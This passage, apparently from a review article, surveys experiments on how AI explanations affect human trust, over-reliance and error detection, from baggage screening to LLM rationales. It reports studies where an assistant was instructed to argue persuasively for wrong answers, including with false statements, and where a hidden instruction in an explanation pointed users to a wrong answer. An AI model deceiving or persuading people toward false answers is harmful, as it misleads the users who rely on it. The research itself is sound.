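If half the people who saw constant explanations rated their trust at 5 or more out of 7, an odds ratio of 3.04 would mean that about 75% of people with explanations on request did so. The confidence interval would run from 56% to 88%.

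Some of these differences could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues analysed the 12 statements separately, with five possible comparisons for each: one between explanation types, one between error types and three between the ways of getting explanations. Of these 60 comparisons, about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone. They report eight that did, so chance is unlikely to account for all of them, but it could account for any one of them.

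The groups were also not strictly comparable. The analysis left out eight of the 79 people in the on-request conditions because they had not viewed explanations both before and after the errors. The people who remained had all shown some interest in explanations, but there was no way to remove uninterested people from the groups that saw explanations automatically.

People who could request explanations ended up reporting more trust in the AI than people who always saw them, but the way people got explanations had no significant effect on agreement with the AI (p = 0.928) or accuracy (p = 0.306). During the AI's errors, people who could request explanations were more likely to open bags and check its wrong answers, with an odds ratio of 1.74 (1.07 to 2.83).

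Participants asked for explanations less often as the session went on, and the odds of a request were 0.43 times as high in the last phase as in the first (0.35 to 0.53). Wang and colleagues say this may signal a decline in trust. But they also propose that asking for an explanation while trust is high may signal a decline, in which case fewer requests would be a good sign. Participants may also have asked less because they had learned what the explanations looked like or were hurrying as time ran out.

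### Why constant explanations might lower trust

Wang and colleagues suggest that constant explanations may have overwhelmed or tired people working against the clock, and that seeing the reasons for every answer may have made people more aware of the AI's flaws. The questionnaires they describe did not measure mental workload, so the experiment cannot test the first idea directly. Trust also did not differ significantly between people who got constant explanations and people who got none, so there is no sign that constant explanations lowered it. Being able to ask for explanations may have raised trust, but the experiment did not directly compare explanations on request with no explanations.

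People may also skim explanations that appear every time. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants first decided alone, then saw an AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation. For some participants, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of them missed it. In 44.8% of cases, people looked at the explanation for less than five seconds.

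These people were not necessarily careless. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant's first answer. People generally spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when they already agreed with it, and those who decided quickly were no less accurate than those who took longer. Spillner and colleagues concluded that their test was a poor measure of whether people took the task seriously. The result does suggest, though, that many people deal with constant explanations by ignoring them, which would make overload less likely.

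### Other experiments on explanations on demand

An earlier experiment found a slight difference in the opposite direction. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues asked people to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals. A simulated AI, correct 75% of the time, suggested replacements. The analysis covered 199 people.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, choose their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. These three designs were intended to make people think before seeing the AI's suggestion. Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.72 with the three designs combined and 3.91 when the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, trust was significantly lower with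 the three designs, at 3.56 compared with 3.89.

The three designs reduced over-reliance. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people followed it 48% of the time with the designs and 64% of the time when the suggestion appeared immediately. On those meals, they picked the right ingredient 27% of the time with the designs and 8% with immediate suggestions, while people with no AI picked it 49% of the time. Overall performance was about the same with the designs as with immediate suggestions.

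Several differences could explain why the two experiments had different results for trust. In the meal experiment, people had to press a button to see the AI's suggestion and its explanation, whereas baggage screeners always saw the AI's answer and could ask only for the reasons. The trust figures from the meal experiment also include people who had to wait 30 seconds for every suggestion, which may have annoyed them. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three designs, so their results cannot isolate the effect of letting people ask.

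*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) used the student task with 300 people and found that explanations increased reported trust only among those who had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Participants in the baggage experiment saw the AI's answer from the start, so its results may not carry over to systems that ask for the user's answer first. Spillner and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between reported trust and reliance, which makes it less surprising that explanations on request improved ratings in the baggage experiment but left agreement unchanged.

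The system could also choose when to show an explanation. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested counter-explanations, which give reasons against the AI's answer. Showing them when users' trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10–23% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8–20%. Showing them all the time helped less, and in one task people with high trust did worse than with no intervention. This may be because people look less closely at counter-explanations that always appear.

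Wang and colleagues recommend a mixed approach. A system could show explanations automatically when a case seems difficult for the AI, for example because its confidence is low, and let users request them for other cases. This would reduce clutter, but confident errors would go unexplained unless the user asked. Their rule of explaining only hard bags also left all three errors unexplained.

### Applying the results at an airport

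According to *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening* (Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi, 2025), airports increasingly use AI to detect prohibited items. But Wang and colleagues caution against applying their results directly to professional screeners. Screeners may be more sceptical of AI because of their training and experience, and may take a missed item more seriously because they know the possible consequences.

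The errors were also unusual, because real detectors are more likely to fail on difficult bags, where people are less likely to notice an error and may be more willing to forgive it. Wang and colleagues add that the 12 correct answers at the start may have given participants too good an impression of the AI and led them to rely on it too much during the errors. A different number of errors, or a mixture of false alarms and misses, might have had other effects.

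Two thirds of the bags that the AI judged correctly contained prohibited objects, a far higher share than at a real checkpoint. Most bags there are harmless, so a good detector would report most of them as clear and give the screener no map or examples to inspect. Wang and colleagues have started a field study with airport security officers from the US Transportation Security Administration.

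## When an explanation helps a user notice an AI error and when it hides one

In the baggage experiment, people with saliency maps rejected more wrong answers than people with similar examples, but most of them had no picture beside the errors. A picture beside a wrong label may contain a clue to the error or only support the label. The screener may overlook a clue, and a screener who notices it still has to decide whether to reject the software's answer.

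Explanations lead users to reject few errors, because each of these steps can fail. Suppose the display contains a clue for 60% of wrong labels, and the screener notices half of those clues and acts on 80% of the ones noticed. The clues then lead the screener to reject only 24% of wrong labels (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8). A better explanation could raise any of these numbers, but it could also make the other wrong labels more convincing, so that the screener accepts some they would have rejected without an explanation.

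### Wrong answers and wrong explanations

An AI's explanation can be wrong when its answer is right, or vice versa. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of AI advice on chest X-rays, three radiologists rated the clinical correctness of each explanation on a seven-point scale, separately from whether the AI's answer was right. Clinical correctness differs from faithfulness to the model and from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation.

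Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues point out in *Imperfections of XAI* that researchers have studied incorrect advice but neglected incorrect explanations. In their experiment, 136 participants, recruited partly through birdwatching and conservation groups, each identified 12 birds, first alone and then with an AI's label and an explanation. About half saw a description in words, such as a yellow belly with black stripes on the breast. The others saw the three most similar training photographs, without species names. The AI labelled six birds correctly and six incorrectly, and in each set only three of the six explanations fitted the AI's label.

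| AI's label | Photographs shown | Likely effect on a user who can tell the species apart |
|---|---|---|
| Right | All of the named species | Deserved reassurance |
| Right | Mostly or all other species | False warning |
| Wrong | All of the named species | False reassurance |
| Wrong | Mostly or all other species | A clue to the error |

In one case, the AI called a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler, but all three photographs in its explanation showed Tennessee warblers. The researchers counted the explanation as incorrect because it did not match the AI's label, even though the photographs showed the correct species.

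When the AI was right, photographs that matched the label made non-experts more willing to give up a wrong first answer. Read as log odds, the coefficients imply that matching photographs multiplied a non-expert's odds of switching by about 2.8 and made almost no difference to an expert's. When the AI was wrong and the person's first answer was right, the coefficient of −1.40 implies that matching photographs cut the odds of keeping that answer to about a quarter of what they were with photographs that did not match. (The paper's text describes the opposite result at one point, but the sign of the coefficient supports this reading.) For descriptions in words, matching the label had no significant effect on whether people kept right answers.

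This helps explain how similar examples performed in the baggage experiment, where the pictures always came from the class the software had named.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites the bird experiment as evidence that incorrect explanations reduce accuracy, particularly among non-experts. It also describes an experiment on architectural styles in which incorrect written explanations reduced people's accuracy both with the AI and when they later worked alone. The paper objects that neither experiment measured whether people understood the AI, so the explanations may only have changed how much people trusted or followed it. This objection is serious if the aim is to teach people about the AI, but less so for studying when people follow it.

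### Convincing support for a wrong answer

An explanation that fits a wrong answer can mislead people even if it accurately reports what the AI used. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) asked 136 people to judge an AI's answers to questions about short texts. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and wasn't told how often the AI erred. Every explanation supported the answer it came with.

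One question asked what title Genghis Khan received after his death. The text gives the title as Khagan, but the AI answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". The saliency map highlighted the words "posthumously declared", which come just before the AI's answer in the text. A reader who glanced at the highlights would find a word that matched the question.

Some participants saw highlights from one of two algorithms, integrated gradients and conservative LRP. Others saw highlights that people had made in an earlier stage. Others saw only the AI's answer highlighted in the text. Three groups saw written explanations, and two groups saw no explanation. Participants believed that all the explanations came from the AI. The highlighting and written groups answered different sets of questions, so their scores are comparable only within each set.

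| Question set | Explanation | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | None | 79.2% |
| Highlighting | Integrated gradients | 80.8% |
| Highlighting | Conservative LRP | 72.5% |
| Highlighting | Made by people | 71.9% |
| Highlighting | AI's answer only | 71.7% |
| Writing | None | 72.5% |
| Writing | Written by people | 76.7% |
| Writing | Written by ChatGPT | 67.5% |
| Writing | Sentences taken from the text | 67.5% |

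None of the differences within a set was statistically significant, and some groups had only 15 people. Whether the AI was right affected participants' accuracy far more. They correctly judged 95% of its right answers but only 52% of its wrong ones. In 261 of their 290 mistakes, they accepted a wrong answer.

People rated the human highlights 1.2 points more helpful than integrated gradients on a five-point scale, but the group with integrated gradients had the highest score. Pafla and colleagues suggest that scattered, unconvincing highlights made people read more carefully, and people did take longer with them. Across the experiment, participants who trusted the AI more judged its answers less accurately (a correlation of −0.38), and so did those who found the explanations more helpful (−0.26).

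These correlations fit the idea that plausible explanations hide errors, but causation could also run the other way, because participants rated their trust after the last question. Someone who had caught all four wrong answers would have good reason to report little trust, while someone who had missed them would think the AI had done well. Participants inclined to accept the AI's answers were also at a disadvantage because half of the answers were wrong. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the more trusting participants might have scored higher.

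### Expectation violation

Users often begin to notice an error when the AI's answer doesn't match what they expected, which researchers call an expectation violation. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) tested whether expectation violations link an AI's errors to lower trust.

The 218 participants assessed six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. For each applicant, they read a CV, saw an AI's suitability score from 0% to 100% and then gave their own. Graduate students in organisational psychology had judged each applicant's true suitability in advance. The AI's scores were accurate for the three applicants in one block and 40% lower than the true suitability for the three in the other. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as grades and language skills, had affected the score.

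When a score was too low, the bars in its chart were also too low, by one or two points on a scale from −2 to +2. In one chart, an applicant's final grade counted strongly against them and their English counted somewhat against them, although their CV showed an above-average grade and fluent English. A participant who compared the chart with the CV could see where the AI had made a mistake.

On a five-point scale, participants found inaccurate scores more surprising than accurate ones (3.36 versus 2.74) and trusted the AI less when it gave them (2.53 versus 2.97). Once the analysis controlled for surprise, the AI's accuracy was no longer related to trust. Participants' own ratings differed from the AI's scores by 26.9 points when the scores were inaccurate and 14.7 points when they were accurate. Surprise accounted for about 43% of the difference between those two figures.

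Hunsicker and colleagues think anchoring may explain part of the gap that surprise did not. People may start from the number they see and adjust too little, whether or not it surprises them. Some of the gap also has a simpler cause. A person who ignored the AI and rated each CV on its merits would be further from a score that was 40% too low than from an accurate one, even if neither score surprised them.

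The evidence that surprise causes the loss of trust is weaker than it may appear from the statistics. Hunsicker and colleagues varied the accuracy of the scores but not how surprising people found them. Participants answered the questions about surprise and trust together, after giving their own rating, so some may have called the AI's score unexpected because they already distrusted it. The registered plan also had perceived competence as the link, and the team gave that role to expectation violation while writing the paper. Still, the result agrees with Biswas and colleagues' finding that people revise their estimates of an AI more often after surprising results.

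The charts did not make the inaccurate scores more surprising, but participants with charts stayed closer to those scores than participants without them. The charts had little effect when the scores were accurate. Participants with charts also felt that they understood the AI better (3.04 compared with 2.58 out of 5). The charts may therefore have affected the final decision to go against the AI. A participant could find a score odd but stay closer to it after seeing five bars that supported it. The team had not planned this analysis as a test of its main hypotheses, so the finding needs repeating.

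### Finding an object and classifying it

A saliency map most helps users notice an error when the AI could have looked in the wrong place. In a cluttered X-ray, a bright patch over an empty shoe makes the mistake obvious. The map is less helpful for a photograph of a single bird, because the AI can focus on the bird and still misidentify it. In interviews about a bird-identification app, reported in *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), a common remark about these maps was "It's just highlighting the bird". Participants wanted the maps to highlight a few distinguishing marks, as a birdwatcher would.

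Examples suit classification better because they show what members of a class look like. But the interviewees complained that examples didn't show which features the AI had used. One also doubted that examples would help a non-expert choose between species that differed only slightly.

Wang and colleagues suggest this difference between tasks is one reason maps did better than examples at baggage screening. That is plausible, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it. Leichtmann and colleagues found that explanations improved decisions about mushrooms, but they combined maps and examples, so the benefit could have come from either. In the leaf and bird tasks where examples helped people catch errors, the examples came from several species. A fair test would use the same rule for choosing examples in both a search task and a classification task.

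The difficulty of a task matters as well as its kind. *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention* (Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) compared an easier task, judging from a picture of a body whether the person was obese, with a harder one, judging from a face whether the person was drowsy. The 209 participants each judged 50 images with an AI's help. Some saw Grad-CAM heatmaps that other people had rated easy to interpret, some saw heatmaps rated hard to interpret, and some saw none.

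The experiment also tested two ways of using an AI. Some participants decided whether to hand each image to the AI before seeing its answer. Others saw the answer first, along with a heatmap if one was provided, and then accepted or rejected it. After every ten images, all participants rated how capable and dependable the AI seemed and how secure and comfortable they felt with it.

Among people who accepted or rejected the AI's answers in the drowsiness task, showing a heatmap lowered both kinds of trust, but a more interpretable map raised both, so a clear map could offset the trust lost by showing one. Heatmaps had no such effects on people who accepted or rejected answers in the obesity task. Maehigashi and colleagues suggest that people could easily judge the AI's obesity answers themselves, and looked to heatmaps for justification only when they could not judge an answer. The results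 for delegation are harder to use because the paper is inconsistent about whether an effect occurred in the easier or the harder task.

The experiment measured trust but did not test whether the maps helped people catch errors. People had judged the same images more accurately than the AI in an earlier stage, so losing trust in it may have been reasonable. But the comparison suggests that users pay more attention to an explanation when they cannot judge the case by eye, which is also when they are least able to tell whether the explanation makes sense.

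### Novices and experts

To find a fault in a feature-based explanation, the user has to know which evidence the AI should have used. Chen and colleagues draw this point from a theoretical paper that describes two useful kinds of knowledge: whether a feature is relevant, and how it should affect the answer. If an explanation highlights an insect's wing, an entomologist may know that the wing is the wrong place to look, while a novice may find the highlight sensible.

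The bird experiment shows how much difference this knowledge makes. A short test divided the participants into 83 experts, who averaged 84% on it, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%.

| Group and explanation | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, description in words | 48% | 57% |
| Experts, photographs | 46% | 55% |
| Non-experts, description in words | 6% | 46% |
| Non-experts, photographs | 8% | 43% |

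The AI was right about half of the birds. Non-experts gained far more from it than experts did. They still did slightly worse than the AI alone, while experts did better. Experts were also more likely to keep a right answer when the AI contradicted it. Non-experts had very few right answers to keep, so the data provide little evidence about how explanations affect non-experts who are right.

With photographs, experts were less willing than non-experts to change a wrong first answer to the AI's correct label. The knowledge that helps people reject bad advice can also make them too confident in their own answers to accept a correction.

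*Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) reports a similar problem with examples in an unfamiliar script. People who did not know Kannada, a script from southern India, tended to quickly accept an AI's misclassified characters as correct. People who know a script have seen how much a character can vary before it becomes a different one. A few similar examples do not teach novices where that boundary lies, so the paper suggests showing the range of variation within each class.

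Novices may also follow an AI more closely outside the laboratory. Chen and colleagues cite a child welfare study by Cheng and Chouldechova in which less experienced caseworkers' decisions stayed closer to an algorithm's risk scores, while senior workers tended to do further screening themselves.

But expertise does not guarantee that an explanation will help. Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues (2025) tested retired Dutch police officers and members of the public in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*. Over eight rounds, participants read notes from a fictional investigation, chose where to send police patrols, saw the AI's choice and then made a final decision. The AI's choice came with a written explanation, a visual one, both or neither.

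Among the 180 members of the public, the type of explanation made no significant difference to any of four measures of appropriate or calibrated trust, or to how much people said they trusted the AI. However, they rated the visual and combined explanations as more useful than no explanation. The 12 officers reported more trust with the combined explanation but showed no major difference in appropriate trust. Officers given the combined explanation rated their trust at an average of 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other officers. Each group had only about three officers, so one person's rating could produce much of that gap.

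Participants in this task had little chance of using the explanations to spot an AI error. The researchers had assigned the correct location, and participants could check the AI's reasons only against the notes, not against the street itself. Half of the officers wrote that they followed their own reasoning first and then looked at the AI's recommendation, so they had already formed a view when they saw the explanation.

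### High and low AI confidence

Many systems also display a confidence level, which gives the user another possible clue. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two of their earlier experiments, in which 146 people judged loan applications and 96 screened job candidates. Each case came with an AI's recommendation and its confidence level. Some participants also saw how much each feature had influenced that recommendation. Others saw what the paper calls a model-centric explanation, such as a rule or a summary of how the AI generally behaves.

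In 1,066 decisions where the AI was right, both its confidence and the type of explanation were related to people's accuracy. These are the rates that the published coefficients imply:

| AI's confidence | Model-centric explanation | Feature-based explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 49% correct | 59% correct |
| High | 73% correct | 81% correct |

Feature-based explanations helped by a similar amount whether the AI's confidence was high or low. High confidence made a larger difference than the explanations did. The odds of a correct decision were 2.8 times as high when the AI was confident, but this may be partly because an AI is usually more confident about easy cases, and people probably find many of the same cases easy. To isolate the effect of stated confidence, researchers would have to show different confidence levels for the same application.

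Cau and Spano found that when the AI was wrong and had low confidence, the effect of the explanation depended on the participant's need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys demanding mental work. Feature-based explanations made people with a low need for cognition less likely to copy the wrong answer, but made people with a high need more likely to copy it. They suggest that concrete details discouraged the first group from copying blindly, while the second group thought harder about the explanation and found reasons to believe it.

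This result rests on only 133 decisions, and its p-value of 0.041 is close to the usual threshold. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the paper describes a fall in copying from 28% to 11% among people with a low need for cognition, but the coefficients for the hiring task imply a fall from 81% to 62%. The comparison also leaves out errors that the AI makes with high confidence, for which users most need a clue from the explanation because the stated confidence is misleading.

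### The cost of checking

The failures in these experiments support the common criticism that explanations mostly make people accept whatever the AI tells them. Chen and colleagues list four studies in which feature-based explanations increased over-reliance compared with the AI's answer alone. In one, Wang and Yin compared several types of explanation and found that examples did even less than feature-based explanations to improve appropriate reliance. Yet Hunsicker and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Wang and Yin as evidence that explanations can help people recognise inaccurate outputs. They modelled their bar charts on that paper's but found the opposite effect.

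Averages across studies do not settle whether explanations help. Pafla and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues that found only nine suitable studies among hundreds. Adding explanations to AI advice had no significant effect on people's performance, and effects could be as small as 0.07 standard deviations. By the usual formula, an experiment would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. An average near zero could also mean that explanations help in some tasks and do harm in others.

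Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) suggest why the effect of explanations might vary. According to Chen and colleagues' description of that work, people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the ease of deferring to the AI. On this view, over-reliance is partly a choice, and many explanations fail to reduce it because checking them takes too much effort.

A made-up example shows how an explanation can change that choice in either direction. Suppose accepting a wrong label costs a screener 15 cents, the screener thinks one label in ten is wrong, and a check always reveals the truth. A check then saves 1.5 cents on average. If the screener would give up 2 cents to avoid the effort of checking, accepting every label makes sense. A saliency map that leads straight to the right part of the X-ray might reduce that figure to 1 cent, and checking becomes worthwhile. But if the map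 also makes the AI seem so competent that the screener expects only one wrong label in twenty, a check saves 0.75 cents, which is less than 1 cent, and the screener goes back to accepting every label.

Several results fit this account, although none of the experiments was designed to test it. The bar charts in the hiring task did not help participants notice errors, and to use them, participants had to find five facts in a CV that also contained irrelevant details. The effort of checking could also explain why photographs of leaves helped more than charts, since people can compare photographs at a glance.

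The account may also explain why the highlights in the question-answering task made so little difference. The texts had no more than 175 words, so participants could find the answer themselves almost as quickly as they could study the highlights. The highlights therefore saved little effort, and they could still make a wrong answer look well supported. Pafla and colleagues think saliency maps may be more useful in longer texts, where they could show readers where to start.

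## Written explanations from language models

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences. The baggage software could display a message that the object is probably a knife because it has a long straight edge and a narrow grip, instead of highlighting part of the X-ray. Maps and examples leave the final judgement to the screener, but a written explanation, or rationale, is an argument for the answer, with favourable points selected and the conclusion already drawn.

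Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that a written explanation can be readable and persuasive without being faithful to the model, that is, without describing how the model reached its answer.

A language model writes piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict whether students would pass a course before explaining its answer, so the words of the explanation could not have influenced the answer. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out its steps before the answer, so the steps can influence it. However, in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) do not treat these steps as a faithful record, citing research by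 Turpin and colleagues (2023) showing that the steps can misrepresent what determined the answer.

### Visual puzzles

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In the first experiment, 27 master's students solved up to 16 puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing and eight options for filling it. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation, and could change their own answer after each. For half of the session, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the answers and wrote the explanations. For the other half, DCNet, a neural network trained on this kind of puzzle, gave the answers, and its occlusion heatmaps served as the explanations.

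| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer raised participants' accuracy by about 13 percentage points, and reading the explanation did not raise it further. Their confidence hardly changed after they saw the answer but rose after they read the explanation. When the AI was wrong and participants had first disagreed with it, they were right 33.7% of the time both before and after reading the explanation, so there was no sign that the explanation helped them catch errors.

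These figures combine written explanations and heatmaps. The experiment also had no group that looked at each puzzle a third time without an explanation, so some of the extra confidence may have come from having more time to think.

Cohen and colleagues gave 100 students ten hard puzzles, with 20 students in each of five conditions. The AI was right on six puzzles and wrong on four, so a student who accepted every answer would have scored 60%. Students without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and those with it solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on the condition. Explanations, heatmaps and probabilities did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's answer alone.

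Students recovered from 13 of 80 errors (16.2%) with written explanations and 30 of 80 (37.5%) when they saw the AI's probability for each option. Each group had 20 students, who faced four errors each. A test across the four groups with AI narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055).

The groups also saw answers from different models. Claude's answers came with written explanations, while DCNet's came with probabilities. If Claude's wrong answers were more tempting, fewer students would have recovered from them even without an explanation. DCNet also often spread its probabilities over several options, which showed students that its answer was uncertain.

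Students working alone solved only a quarter of the puzzles, so some students who rejected a wrong answer probably could not find the right one. Low recovery here therefore does not always mean that students blindly accepted wrong answers.

### Law-school admission questions

Written explanations did much better in a third experiment, in which 80 students answered ten logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, a law-school admission test. The AI was again right on six questions and wrong on four. ChatGPT-5 supplied all the answers and probabilities. One group saw explanations that ChatGPT-5 generated, and another saw explanations that experts had written for an earlier study.

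| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Error recovery | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

With ChatGPT-5's explanations, students accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. Explanations that just made every answer more persuasive would not have had both effects. Only this group scored above 60%, the score students would have got by accepting every answer, but it still left more than half of the errors uncorrected.

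Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems. An LSAT question is a short argument, and a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text of the question. In the visual puzzles, the reader had to translate a written description back into shapes and positions. Probabilities may have helped less with the LSAT because ChatGPT-5 often assigned high probabilities to its wrong answers.

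The task, the model and the quality of the explanations all changed between the experiments, so the results cannot show which of these mattered. Each group had only 20 students, all with backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance* reports the same test statistic for recovery and for accuracy on the LSAT, which suggests a copying error in one of them. Newer models have replaced both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT-5. The newer models make fewer errors, but their errors may be harder to spot.

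### Persuasive explanations of uncertain predictions

An explanation for a wrong prediction can be free of flaws, unlike an argument for a wrong LSAT answer. For example, an AI may predict that a student will pass a class because the student studies hard and has never failed one. The student may still fail, and a reader who checks every sentence of the explanation against the student's record may find nothing wrong.

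In an experiment by Marusich and colleagues, 320 participants predicted either whether students would pass or whether people earned more than a certain income. Each participant made 20 decisions with a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. After each decision, they learned whether their own choice was correct. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

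The explanations did not significantly affect accuracy, but people followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. The persuasive style had a similar but weaker effect. Reliance declined with the extreme style, perhaps because participants found it unconvincing. They also took longest to decide with this style.

Much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Marusich and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but its result is consistent with the unchanged accuracy. With two possible answers and an AI that is right 70% of the time, accuracy stays the same if people accept 3 percentage points more of its right predictions and 7 points more of its wrong ones.

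### Explanations and the evidence behind them

A system can also show readers the material it used. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence*, participants could open two evidence documents for each claim. One claim was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged this false, and one version of its explanation traced the claim to a misrepresented quotation. The original quotation was only about badly placed windmills, and participants could open the document to read it in full.

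Participants said they used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions. Those with written explanations said they used the explanation in about 60%. They rated explanations as more useful when the AI was right than when it was wrong (5.30 vs. 4.56 out of 7). Some wrote that a mismatch between the explanation and the evidence helped them find a mistake in the AI's reasoning, which they could not have noticed from the explanation alone.

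Evidence also needs to be checked. When the researchers had removed the names of the sources, some participants treated statistics as a sign that a document was credible.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found clearer benefits from showing evidence without a verdict. Raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, with help from an AI fact-checker that searched the web. The researchers tested ten forms of help on the 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least confident. The fact-checker was right about these sentences 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people working without it.

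People relied too much on the AI when the help they received included its verdict and confidence. Search results and quoted evidence alone helped people when the AI was right and did not mislead them when it was wrong. When the AI handled the sentences it was confident about and people with evidence handled the rest, together they judged 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

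As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms that steered them towards the AI's answer made them less accurate. A single-session experiment would not have shown this change.

People who check an AI's work are most useful when they catch its mistakes, and AI assistance may make them worse at this. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, asked 416 people to judge 3,957 items, for example by deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. For each item, the researchers took the most common answer among three people. Some people worked without help. Others saw three candidate answers, each with a short rationale, from Sonnet, one of Anthropic's Claude models. A third group worked through subtasks that Google's Gemini had set out and partly filled in.

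| Correct verdicts | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet wrong; candidate answers and rationales | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini wrong; subtasks | 36.2% | 21.8% |

When the models were right, people's accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher with candidate answers and 11.5 points higher with subtasks than without help. But overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks.

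Sonnet's three candidate answers sometimes included the right one even when its first choice was wrong. In such cases, people who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time on one of the eight sets of items and 16% on another. They saw the candidates in random order without knowing which one Sonnet preferred, so they were not deferring to its ranking. The wrong candidate's rationale may have been more convincing, or people may have been prone to the same mistake as Sonnet.

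Shi and colleagues treat these as observational comparisons, so the help may not have caused all the differences. They also sorted items by whether the model was wrong when it answered alone, and that answer may differ from the advice people saw. Rationales always came with candidate answers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rationales.

### Assistants that are consistently wrong

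People who talk to a chatbot can question its explanation, and over several conversations they might learn whether to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant and could change their answers. In the first three experiments, the assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, since withdrawn. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements.

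During the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. It agreed with the participant's first answer in two of them and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth, it always disagreed. The first two experiments used a question for the fifth conversation that the participant had been unsure about, and the assistant was right half the time. The third used the question the participant had been most confidently right about, so the assistant was always wrong. The table shows how often participants ended up with the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

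| Assistant's first four answers | Unsure, with feedback | Unsure, no feedback | Confidently right, with feedback | Confidently right, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% | Not tested | Not tested |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

When people received feedback, they followed an assistant less if it had been wrong before. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference, and even the gap between 38% and 48% was not significant. An assistant that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89% of people who were unsure, almost the same share as one that had always been right.

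Feedback did not fully protect people. After learning that the assistant had been wrong four times, 61% of those who were unsure still ended up with its answer. A good record also misled people. Of those who knew the assistant had been right four times, 67% gave up a right answer they had been sure of.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in such assistants usually starts high and falls when people see errors, rather than building up from a low level. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded people in 83% of first conversations in which it disagreed with them and 90% after four right answers, which was not a significant rise. But it argued for the right answer more often in those first conversations than in the last ones, which may have hidden some growth in trust. In an unplanned comparison that removed this difference, its success rose from 74% to 90%. The third experiment also suggests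 that confirmed successes can add trust. People gave in to an always-right assistant more often with feedback (67%) than without it (38%), though Jones and colleagues did not test that difference on its own.

The third experiment replaced some of the conversations with a single line stating the assistant's answer. When people received feedback, this line persuaded 25% of them if the assistant had been right before and 6% if it had been wrong. Conversations were more persuasive than the single line, but the effect of a good record was not significantly larger in conversations. People may therefore have treated the assistant as a signal that was usually right or usually wrong, without forming a closer relationship with it.

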